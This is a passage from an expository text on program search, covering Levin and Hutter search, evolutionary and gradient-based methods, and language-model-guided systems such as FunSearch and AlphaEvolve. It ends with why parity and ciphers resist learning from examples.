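| 1,000 bits | about 10^275 years |
| 480,000 bits | about 10^144,469 years |

These times still have to be multiplied by t. If the 60-bit program needs a million steps to run and check, finding it takes about two weeks. Sixty bits can store only seven or eight characters of ordinary text, and 100 bits can store twelve or thirteen.

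The last row is LeNet-5, the handwriting network with 60,000 parameters of 8 bits each. A search could instead look for a shorter program that learns to read digits from examples. But even a learning program of 1,000 bits, about one line of code, would take far too long to find. A faster computer helps very little, because one ten times as fast can reach programs only about three bits longer in the same time.

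### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search slows every step of the right program by a factor of 2^l because it never gives that program more than a tiny share of the machine's time. If the search could identify the right program, it could stop running the others. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that does this by searching for proofs.

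The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, which can simply be a correct program that is too slow. Three processes then run side by side:

- One goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, with a tenth of the machine's time. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same answers as the specification and takes no longer than a stated time bound. It adds each such program to a list.
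- Another tenth goes to working out the time bounds of the listed programs for the input at hand, and noting which is lowest.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far. It gets 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, and the machine switches to a better program whenever one turns up.

Let p be any program with such a proof, and let t be its proven time bound on the input. Hutter shows that the algorithm takes at most

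5 × t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c

steps, where d and c depend on p but not on the input. The 5 comes from the third process. Because its runs double in length, it may spend up to 4 × t steps before a run is long enough, and it has only 80% of the machine.

The large constant no longer multiplies the program's own running time, and calculating a time bound is usually quick. The machine also no longer has to check the output, because the proof guarantees that it is correct. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n by n tables of numbers. Checking an answer can take about as long as working it out, so Levin search doesn't help. If a much faster method exists and someone could prove that it works, Hutter's algorithm is already within a factor of 5 of its running time for large enough tables, even though nobody knows the method.

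The constant c now includes the time needed to search through proofs. It is roughly 40 × 2^(m+1) × m², where m is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, this is nearly 10^303 steps even without the m² factor, and a formal proof that a useful program is correct would normally be much longer. Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous". Because c doesn't grow with the input, it becomes negligible for large enough inputs, but those inputs would be too large for anyone to store.

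A more basic restriction is that, as Hutter writes, his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. To use it for recognising a handwritten 7, someone would first have to define exactly which pictures show a 7, because the machine has to prove candidate programs equivalent to that definition. Levin search needs only a test, which can be a handful of labelled examples.

### Three examples and a hundred weights

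The search works when the programs are small enough. Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) used a method based on Levin search to find the weights of very simple neural networks. (The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that prints it.) Each network had 100 inputs, which could be on or off, and one output, the sum of the weights of the inputs that were on. In one task the network had to count the inputs that were on, which it does if every weight is 1. In another it had to add up the positions of those inputs, which it does if the first weight is 1, the second 2, and so on.

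The search had only three training examples for each task. That is normally far too few, because infinitely many sets of 100 weights fit three sums. The usual way to train a network is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the error. If an input is off in all three examples, changing its weight doesn't affect the error, so gradient descent leaves that weight at its starting value. When a random half of the inputs are on in each example, this happens to about one weight in eight.

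Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, repeated the experiments with programs made from 13 basic instructions. Each program wrote out the 100 weights and passed if the resulting network got all three examples right. For the counting task, they tried every valid program of up to four symbols, which took 74 runs, and found two solutions. One is 1 0 2 0, where "1 0" means "output whatever is at address 0" and "2 0" means "jump back to address 0". Address 0 holds the program's own first symbol, a 1, so the program sets every weight to 1. For the adding task, they found an eight-symbol program that sets aside a memory cell, then repeatedly adds 1 to it and writes out the result. Searching up to that length took 34,341 runs.

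All these programs also gave the right answer on every other input. Three examples were enough because the search tried short programs first, and very few short programs fit even three examples. But the method depends on the correct weights having a short description. If the 100 weights had been random numbers, no short program would have printed them, and the search would have failed or returned the wrong weights. Schmidhuber claimed only that the method got results on "certain toy problems" that earlier neural network methods could not match, and said that large applications needed much more work.

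The choice of language also greatly affected the length of the search. When Piepenbrock and Brugman replaced the output instruction with one that also had to specify which weight to write to, the shortest solution to the adding task grew from eight symbols to nine. Searching up to that length took 227,417 runs, almost seven times as many. A more recent reconstruction, cybertronai's *levin-add-positions*, shortened the search by using a language suited to the task. The language has only six instructions, including "load the position of the current input" and "add to the total", and each program automatically runs once for every input. The search found a three-instruction solution after 58 attempts, in about a thousandth of a second, and the solution was right on all 200 new inputs. Most of the work had gone into designing the language, which already contained nearly everything the task needed.

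### Reusing earlier solutions

A programmer who designs a language for each task is supplying knowledge by hand. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of program length, suggested that a machine could build up this knowledge for itself. As Chedid describes the idea, if the machine stores its solutions to earlier problems, a new program can be shorter because it can refer to a stored solution by a short name instead of spelling it out. Each bit saved halves the search.

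Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, applies this approach to a series of tasks. When it finds a program that works, it freezes the program in memory, where later programs can call it or copy and edit it. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. If the old solution is useless, OOPS has wasted only about half its time. An earlier method of Schmidhuber's lacked this protection. It raised the probability of whatever had just worked, which could slow the search on a different kind of task.

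Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 60 tasks in a row. The first 30 were to print a number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, from one of each up to 30 of each. OOPS took about 0.3 days on an ordinary PC to find a program that handles every case. The other 30 tasks were Towers of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has 2^30 − 1 moves, which is more than a billion, but a short program can generate them all. It moves the top 29 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the 29 back on top, using the same rule each time it moves the 29.

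OOPS found a program for all 30 versions within a few more days. Schmidhuber had chosen the first tasks to teach this kind of self-reference. For example, a program can print 30 1s and 30 2s by putting a 1 before, and a 2 after, the solution for 29. By reusing the earlier program, OOPS found a way to change the probabilities of the instructions it would try next, which made the search 1,000 times faster. Schmidhuber had also given it some instructions designed for the puzzle. The experiment shows that a solution can carry over from one task to another, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen if nobody had arranged the tasks in a helpful order.

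### From length to probability

Program length matters in Levin search only because it determines each program's share of the time. Any other way of dividing up the time will do, as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. If the right program has a share of P and needs t steps, including the check, the same calculation as before gives a total of about

t / P

steps. Levin search is the case where P is 2^−l. With a different source of candidates, a long program need not be expensive. If a source proposes a particular 1,000-bit program once in every thousand attempts, finding it costs about 1,000 × t steps instead of 2^1000 × t.

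Guessing at random doesn't reduce the average time this search takes. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, describe a problem whose answer is a string of n bits that only brute force can find. A machine could guess the first 10 bits and try all the possibilities for the rest, which makes each attempt about a thousand times shorter. But the guess is right only about once in a thousand attempts, so the average total time is unchanged.

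The running time also depends on when the machine abandons an attempt. Suppose that almost every attempt finishes quickly but one in a million never ends. A machine that runs each attempt to completion before starting another has an infinite average running time. To avoid this, it has to cut attempts off and start again, as Levin search does. If the best cut-off is unknown, standard restart schedules take only a modest factor longer than the best cut-off would.

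Levin doubts that the constants must be huge. He argues that we must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in, because our brains evolved for jumping around in trees and yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He leaves open whether problems like three-colouring have a method that no other could beat by a factor of ten, even on selected cases. His argument from the brain seems weaker than he makes it. The people who proved Fermat's Last Theorem had spent years studying other proofs, so their success may owe as much to learning as to evolution. The argument also leaves out the theorems that people have failed to prove.

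### How much learning can save

Achille and Soatto try to measure how much time learning saves. They consider only tasks whose answers can be reliably tested. A machine with unlimited time doesn't need to learn to solve such a task, because brute force will eventually find an answer. The only benefit of learning is therefore finding one sooner.

Their main result follows from the t/P rule. A solution that a source proposes with probability P can be encoded in log2(1/P) bits, so a better source also compresses solutions better. If learning from past data shortens the code for a solution by k bits, the search becomes 2^k times faster. The possible speed-up therefore depends on how much information the past data and the new solution share. The authors acknowledge that this is simple algebra once they define search time as t/P. The result gives the largest speed-up the data allow, and a real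 training method may achieve less.

A hint in a prompt works the same way as training data. Ten bits of useful information make the search 2^10 (1,024) times faster, which could cut the search time from hours to seconds. If the prompt contains the whole solution, no search is needed.

They also prove a less obvious limit. If the past data and the new task both come from a process whose shortest program has K bits, learning can speed up the search by a factor of at most about 2^K, however much data there is. Learning therefore helps less when the process is simple, because there are few regularities to learn and a search could find the short program without any data by trying about 2^K programs. Learning helps most when there are a great many facts to learn that no search could find.

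In measurements of human writing, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next keeps growing as the stretches get longer, in proportion to about the 0.8th power of their length. Achille and Soatto assume that a version of this pattern also holds for problem-solving, and derive from it that longer solutions gain more from training than shorter ones. The 2^K limit does not depend on this assumption.

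If a system has enough computing power and a way to test its answers, it may solve hard problems by brute force without learning anything it could use elsewhere. Achille and Soatto call such systems "savants" and recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation instead of success alone.

### What an affordable search needs

Both t and 1/P have to be small. The running time t includes the test, which the machine has to run on every candidate that produces an output. If the right program turns up once in a million proposals and a mechanical test takes a microsecond, testing takes about a second. If a person has to look at each candidate for a minute, it takes nearly two years without a break. A fast but inaccurate test is no better, because the search stops at the first program that passes, even if that program is wrong.

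The other requirement is a source that proposes the right program often enough. In these experiments, the knowledge needed to do that came from the people who designed the language or from solutions to earlier tasks. Language models, which have learned from many programs written by people, are now a third source. A computer a thousand times faster makes up for only ten bits of missing knowledge, whereas a good source can supply hundreds.

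## Search guided by scores, gradients and language models

Exhaustive search treats a program that gets 99 of 100 test cases right the same as one that crashes. Guided search uses the difference to choose what to try next. This only helps if better programs resemble slightly worse ones in some way the search can use, so every method relies on an assumption about the space of programs. The oldest method imitates evolution, the most widely used follows a gradient, and the newest has a language model write the next candidate.

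### Evolving programs

In 1958 Richard Friedberg of IBM tried to have a computer improve a program by trial and error. His system swapped instructions in and out of a 64-instruction program and favoured those that had been present when the program succeeded. The system learned a few trivial tasks, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, remarked in 1961 that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

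Small random changes to a program usually break it. Consider the line "total = total + price" in a program that adds up a bill. If we replace a letter in either of the last two words, the program refers to a variable that doesn't exist and stops with an error. If we replace a letter in the first word, the program runs but stores each sum under a new name, so the total never changes. If we replace the plus sign with a minus, the program runs but subtracts each price instead of adding it.

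Improvements also often need several changes at once. There are about 1.1 billion ways to change exactly three characters of that line, using the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard. If only one of these is an improvement, and its three changes help only when made together, the scores give no guidance and the search is no better than an exhaustive one.

John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, made random changes less destructive with a method he called genetic programming, which he set out in a 1992 book. It treats a program as a tree instead of a string of characters. The formula (x × x) + 3, for example, is a plus sign with two branches, "x × x" and "3". The search goes like this:

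1. Generate a few hundred random trees from a fixed set of operations and inputs.
2. Run each one on the test cases and score it.
3. Pick parents at random, giving the better scorers a higher chance.
4. Make children by swapping a branch of one parent for a branch of another (recombination), or by replacing a branch with a new random one (mutation). Copy some parents unchanged.
5. Score the new generation and repeat.

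Recombining (x × x) + 3 with (x + 1) × 2 might put "x × x" in place of "x + 1" and give (x × x) × 2. Every new formula is well-formed because recombination moves only whole branches. In one of Koza's examples, the search had to recover x⁴ + x³ + x² + x from 20 points on its curve. The score was the total error, so a formula that roughly followed the curve did better than one that missed it completely.

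Genetic programming assumes that a branch useful in one program will tend to be useful in another. This is often true of formulas, where "x × x" means the same thing everywhere. In a longer program, a line's effect usually depends on the lines before it, so most swaps still damage the program. The method has worked for finding formulas and for scheduling, but somebody has to design the mutations and swaps by hand for each kind of problem.

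### Gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts a program's numerical parameters without changing its text. The engineer first fixes an architecture, meaning the layout of a neural network and the operations it carries out. Any choice of parameter values then gives a program that runs. These programs form a continuous family because a weight can take any value between 0.3 and 0.4, whereas program text has no intermediate steps between a plus sign and a minus sign.

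Training needs a loss, which is a number that gets smaller as the program does better on the examples. The simplest template has one parameter, w, and outputs w × x. Suppose the only training example says that an input of 2 should give 10, and w starts at 3. The program outputs 6. If the loss is the squared error, it is (6 − 10)² = 16, and its slope as w changes is

2 × (w × x − target) × x = 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16.

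The slope is negative, so increasing w reduces the loss. Gradient descent moves w in the downhill direction by the slope times a small number, the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05,

new w = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8.

The program now outputs 7.6, and the loss is down to 5.76. The next step takes w to 4.28, and further steps bring it closer to 5. Larger steps aren't always better, since a learning rate of 0.3 would have taken w past 5 to 7.8 and raised the loss to 31.36.

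A real network has thousands or billions of parameters, and each step adjusts all of them according to their individual slopes. An engineer could estimate the slopes by changing one parameter slightly at a time and rerunning the network, but this would take 60,000 runs per step for LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits. Backpropagation works backwards from the error through the layers and calculates every slope with roughly as much computation as three runs. Cotra likens this to trying every direction at once, whereas local search tries only a few random changes.

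The loss has to change smoothly with the weights, but engineers often care about a quantity that doesn't, such as the number of misread digits. A tiny change to one weight almost never alters that number, so its slope is nearly always zero. Engineers therefore have the network output a probability for each digit and use a loss that falls as the probability of the correct digit rises. An increase from 0.20 to 0.21 then lowers the loss even if the network still misreads the picture.

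The method works only if the family contains a good program and a downhill path leads to it from a random starting point. With large networks, the first condition is fairly safe to assume. The second can fail even for very short programs, such as one that reports whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described training as a search through programs in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. A programmer who writes code specifies one program, while one who chooses a neural network architecture specifies a region of possible programs for a computer to search. Karpathy says he tried writing a network's weights directly and found it hard. In his comparison, the dataset is the source code and training compiles it into a finished program. Engineers correct mistakes by adding labelled examples of the hard cases instead of editing instructions.

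Karpathy also pointed out that a network takes the same number of steps on every input, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop, the problem Levin search needed time limits to handle. This is true of a single pass through a network, but a language model makes one pass for each word or part of a word and could go on writing forever. Karpathy predicted that trained networks would take over wherever a program is hard to write but easy to test repeatedly. He thought we would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model we understand and a 99% accurate one we don't.

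### Language models as a source of candidates

The essay didn't consider that a trained network might itself write ordinary code. A language model's edits are far more likely than random ones to leave a working program, so P in the t/P rule, the chance of proposing the right program, can be far higher. Systems that use a language model this way mostly follow the same loop:

1. A person writes a starting program and a scoring function.
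2. The system puts one or more earlier programs into a prompt, often with their scores, and asks for a better version.
3. The language model writes new code.
4. The system runs the code and scores it, and throws away anything that crashes or takes too long.
5. It stores the new program with its score, and builds the next prompt from the stored programs.

The model's parameters usually stay fixed, and only the prompts change. The method assumes that the model has learned enough about similar problems to suggest useful changes, and that showing it good programs helps it write better ones.

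FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, used this loop on a problem about points with eight coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2. There are 3^8 = 6,561 such points, and the aim is to collect as many as possible without any three lying on a line. (Lines wrap around, so that 0 follows 2.) The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in some order and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that decides the order, and the score was the size of the collection. FunSearch found a collection of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A short function can describe a very regular collection of hundreds of points, so the search was much smaller than one through the collections themselves.

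*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. The user marks the parts it may change, and the language model writes each edit as a passage to find and its replacement. Gemini 2.0 Flash produces many candidates quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones. The tests go from easy to hard, so weak candidates drop out before the tests that need the most computation.

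If every prompt contained only the best program so far, the search would soon produce variations on one idea. AlphaEvolve's database therefore combines ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each of many types, such as short ones and long ones, and from "island" models, in which several populations evolve separately.

Google uses one of AlphaEvolve's programs to assign jobs to machines in its data centres. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing power that a job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The program gives the machine a score of

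−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two favour machines where the job would use up processing power and memory in equal proportion, so that neither runs out while some of the other is left. DeepMind tested the formula in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, before introducing it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. They preferred it to a neural network trained by reward because it worked better and because engineers can read it.

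### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications, if the method may use complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, though with more additions. A 4 by 4 matrix is also a 2 by 2 matrix whose entries are 2 by 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

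The language model helped to find a search program, which then found the 48 products by gradient descent. Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of breaking up a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication for each piece. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that looks for such pieces by gradient descent, and tried to improve it. A candidate program scored better if it used fewer pieces, and if it did so from more of its random starting points. In the example that DeepMind published, 15 rounds of edits changed the starting values, added random noise and penalised entries that weren't close to whole or half numbers. The evaluator then rounded the entries and checked that the method was exactly right.

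How much this improved on earlier work depends on what counts as the same problem. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they don't work when the entries are themselves matrices. So, unlike Strassen's method, they can't be used to multiply larger matrices by repeatedly splitting them into blocks. In arithmetic with only 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, an earlier DeepMind system had already found a method with 47 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues mention both, and claim the first improvement in 56 years only for their own setting.

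The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the result had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method could need anything from 50 to 144 ordinary multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers, as he points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025).

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon answered that objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, by converting AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only fractions. Their change of coordinates keeps the number of multiplications the same. They also note that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve, which makes it doubtful that DeepMind was first. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a more accurate version.

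The practical gain is still small. According to Dumas and colleagues' formula for the running time, their method takes 48 multiplications and 315 other operations for 4 by 4 matrices, whereas the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions. Their method can be faster only when each entry is itself a large block, so that multiplying two entries takes far longer than adding them. For very large matrices, the number of steps grows as the number of rows to the power of about 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's method.

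DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%. In one case, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, up from 592. The known upper limit is 868. Davis thinks two earlier papers on this problem were mathematically more interesting because their methods are likely to lead to other results. He also complains that DeepMind didn't publish how many attempts, how much computing power or how much human work its results took.

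### Open versions and what they change

Google at first kept AlphaEvolve to itself, but other researchers soon built similar systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The loop therefore doesn't depend on anything that only Google has. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) extends the use of AlphaEvolve itself to programs that calculate with encrypted data.

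Final scores show little about how these systems make progress. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four such systems, each lasting 100 rounds, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numbers in the program, such as a step size. Edits that changed the program's basic approach were rarer but had about one and a half times the odds of raising the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The final program was usually only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most edits were on branches that did not lead to it.

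To find out how much of the progress came from just adjusting numbers, the researchers took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical tasks and used a standard tuning method to try 24 settings of the numbers in each, leaving the rest of the program fixed. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best one from the whole run. One run reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. The language model was still useful for writing the programs, but it was slow at choosing the numbers.

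### Coloured grids

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a system can work out a rule from very few examples. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be "fill in every closed shape" or "continue the pattern until it hits a wall". Program search looks for a program that applies the rule, and tests each candidate on the example pairs.

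In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, including repairs to the most promising failures. He kept the programs that got all of the puzzle's examples right and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles. Later that year the programmer Jeremy Berman scored 54% on a different set with at most 500 programs per puzzle. He used a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put the best programs from each round into the prompts for the next.

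ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in 2025. For it, Berman had the model write its candidate rules in English instead of Python, because many of them are easier to describe than to program. The model then applied the rules in a separate call. This method solved 29% of the puzzles in September 2025, at about 30 dollars per puzzle. In February 2026 a system by Johan Land reached 72.9% at about 39 dollars per puzzle. It is built around GPT-5.2 and combines the answers from several approaches, so its score doesn't measure program search alone.

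### What the successful searches share

All these searches used an automatic test that gave partial credit. A formula can follow a curve more or less closely, a collection of points can be larger or smaller, and a program for a grid puzzle can get two examples out of three right. Without partial credit, the test can't guide the search. For example, if a program is meant to guess a password, a guess that is one letter off scores the same as any other wrong guess.

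Each trial also has to be limited in how much computing it takes, and the limit depends on how many trials the search needs. FunSearch used millions of samples, so each test could take at most about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and can use around 100 hours of computing on each test. A million tests of 20 minutes take about 330,000 hours, which is not much more than 3,000 tests of 100 hours. A search with better candidates needs fewer tests, so each test can take much more computing. The search still can't wait for people to carry out experiments by hand, and Novikov and colleagues leave out tasks that need such experiments.

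An automatic test can also take a lot of human work to write. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### More attempts or better ones

A search can make progress by trying more candidates or by trying better ones. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding the right program, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of finding it, and two thousand have an 86% chance. If each attempt has a one in a million chance, two thousand attempts have a 0.2% chance. More attempts therefore help very little unless the method that generates the candidates is already fairly good.

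Sampling more programs from a language model can solve more problems, but the returns diminish. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a language model a set of real software bugs to fix. It fixed 16% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each, counting a bug as fixed if at least one attempt was right. Greenblatt found that doubling the number of programs solved only about three more puzzles in every hundred.

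In *Position Paper*, Juliano (2019) argued that reducing the number of candidates a search needs helps more than reducing the compute each one takes, and that a perfect system would need only one. FunSearch needed millions of samples and AlphaEvolve needed thousands, which seems to support this. Davis found this drop the most surprising thing about AlphaEvolve and wanted to know what caused it. AlphaEvolve used better language models, but its prompts also contained more information and it could change more of the program, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

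DeepMind separated some of them by removing one part of AlphaEvolve at a time and giving each version the same computing budget. On matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small language model, when the prompt lacked background information, or when every prompt contained the original program instead of the best ones so far. That last version could still make plenty of attempts, but it couldn't build on them. So better models and feedback from earlier attempts both helped, though DeepMind ran these comparisons on only two problems, with three runs for each version.

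Feedback may matter less on other tasks. Pelleriti and colleagues cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones. They also took 36 cases where a run had set a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically scored 76% as much as the record-setting one. This doesn't show that most of the gain is repeatable, as the researchers conclude, because the program in the prompt may already have scored at least 76% as much.

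Another way to get better candidates is to train the language model on the results of its own search. Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer did this for the first version of the ARC puzzles. A program that fails one puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle whose answers are the program's outputs, so failures can also serve as training examples. After several rounds of searching and training, their system, which used fairly small, openly available models, solved 52% of a public set of puzzles.

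On ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook the elaborate search in the same month as Land's result. It scored 77% at about a dollar per puzzle, with no outside program to generate and test candidates. But before they answer, models like this write out long chains of reasoning in which they can try a rule, check it against the examples and drop it. Some of the search now happens inside a single attempt, so the number of attempts no longer measures how much a system has searched.

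## Simple programs that guided search fails to find

Guided search works when a nearly right program scores better than a badly wrong one. This isn't the case for some tasks that very short programs can solve. The standard example is parity, in which the program is given d bits and has to determine whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. If there are six bits and the subset is the first, third and fourth, the answer is odd for 101100 (three 1s) and even for 100100 (two).

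Anyone who knows the subset can write this program in one line, which adds up the chosen bits and checks whether the total is odd. Finding the subset from examples is also easy with the right method. Take three bits, and let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 for a bit in the subset and 0 for any other. Three examples give three equations:

- 110 is odd, so s1 + s2 is odd;
- 011 is odd, so s2 + s3 is odd;
- 111 is even, so s1 + s2 + s3 is even.

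The first and third together give s3 = 1. The second then gives s2 = 0, and the first gives s1 = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations. Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that for d bits it needs a number of examples proportional to d, and about d³ steps. With 30 bits, a few more than 30 random examples are nearly always enough to identify the subset, and a computer finds it in a fraction of a second.

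### Why gradient descent gets almost no signal

Any two different parity programs agree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one bit is in one program's subset but not the other's. Changing that bit changes only one program's answer, so for every two inputs that differ only in that bit, the programs agree on one and disagree on the other. A candidate that has 14 of the 15 hidden bits right therefore scores 50%, the same as random guessing. As in the password problem, the score doesn't show that the candidate is close.

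A neural network doesn't have to guess one subset at a time, so its thousands of weights might still pick up some hint of the right one. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that the hint is tiny whatever the network. Write the answers as +1 and −1. Let p be the network's output, h the right answer, and g the rate at which p changes with some weight. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope for that weight is the average over all inputs of

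(p − h) × g = p × g − h × g.

The p × g part is the same whichever subset is the hidden one. Everything the slope reveals about the subset is in the average of h × g, which measures how well the right answers correlate with g. Different parities don't correlate with each other at all, so g can't correlate strongly with many of them. In fact, if we square its correlations with all 2^d parities and add them up, the total is just the average of g². Adding up over all the weights, and writing G² for an upper limit on the total average of g², we get

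variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G² / 2^d.

So the part of the gradient that points to the right subset is typically at most G × 2^(−d/2). For 30 bits, that is about 0.00003G. Engineers estimate the gradient from a batch of examples, and with 1,000 examples the sampling error is roughly 0.03G, a thousand times larger than the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples per step.

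Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 × d units, which is wide enough to represent every parity on d bits. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The networks were small by today's standards, but a larger one wouldn't escape the bound unless G grew exponentially with d.

The bound makes failure very likely but doesn't quite prove it. It concerns the gradient at one fixed setting of the weights, and the full theorem about failure assumes that each gradient comes with a tiny worst-case error. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that the theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary training on random examples, and that the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from the gradients on a list of inputs. Networks can even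 learn parity efficiently if someone chooses their starting weights in an elaborate way, but that person has then more or less built a learning procedure into the weights. A language model can also avoid the problem by writing code for Gaussian elimination, which textbooks describe, but that search would use knowledge from elsewhere instead of the gradient on the parity examples.

Parity is not the only hard case. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved target is enough on its own to guarantee that gradient methods learn. Rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and not D)", with any number of brackets, are also hard to learn. According to *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020), noisy gradient descent can need a number of steps exponential in the cube root of n to learn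 such rules on n inputs, if it must work for every possible distribution of inputs.

### Small subsets

Networks do learn parity when the hidden subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits from 30, so the same bound allows a signal of about 1 in 64 instead of 1 in 33,000.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of two, three or four bits out of up to 30. For every kind, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, where n is the total number of bits and k is the number that determine the parity. This is close to the best possible for any method that learns only from noisy averages over the data. For large subsets, such as when k is half of n, the number of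 steps is still exponential in n.

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. The gradient had been strengthening the relevant weights all along, but too slightly to affect accuracy. A blind search would sometimes get lucky near the start, but Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. A search can therefore be making progress while accuracy stays flat, though someone who could see only the accuracy would have no way to tell.

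### Wrong labels and ciphers

A single wrong label can ruin the answer that Gaussian elimination gives. If 5% of labels are wrong, about one in five batches of 30 examples is free of errors, so with 30 bits we can try several batches and check each answer on further examples. With 300 bits, we need batches of 300 examples, and only about one in five million is free of errors. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that the best known algorithm for noisy parity on d bits with large subsets takes time of about 2 to the power of d / log d, up to a constant in the exponent. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that nobody can do much better.

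An ordinary cipher scrambles its input using a secret key, which may be 128 bits long. Once we fix the key, the cipher is a short program that runs very fast. But the outputs of a good cipher look random to anyone without the key, however many inputs and outputs they have already seen. If a method could learn from those examples, in a reasonable time, to predict new outputs noticeably better than chance, it would have broken the cipher.

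In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant made this kind of argument with public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can produce unlimited labelled examples by encrypting random 0s and 1s and recording which was which. A method that learned from these examples to tell encrypted 0s from encrypted 1s would be decrypting them. Kearns and Valiant showed that learning even fairly simple classes of programs, such as logical formulas, would be as hard as problems this encryption relies on, such as factoring certain large numbers. This holds whatever form the learned program takes, because any program that predicts the bits breaks the encryption.

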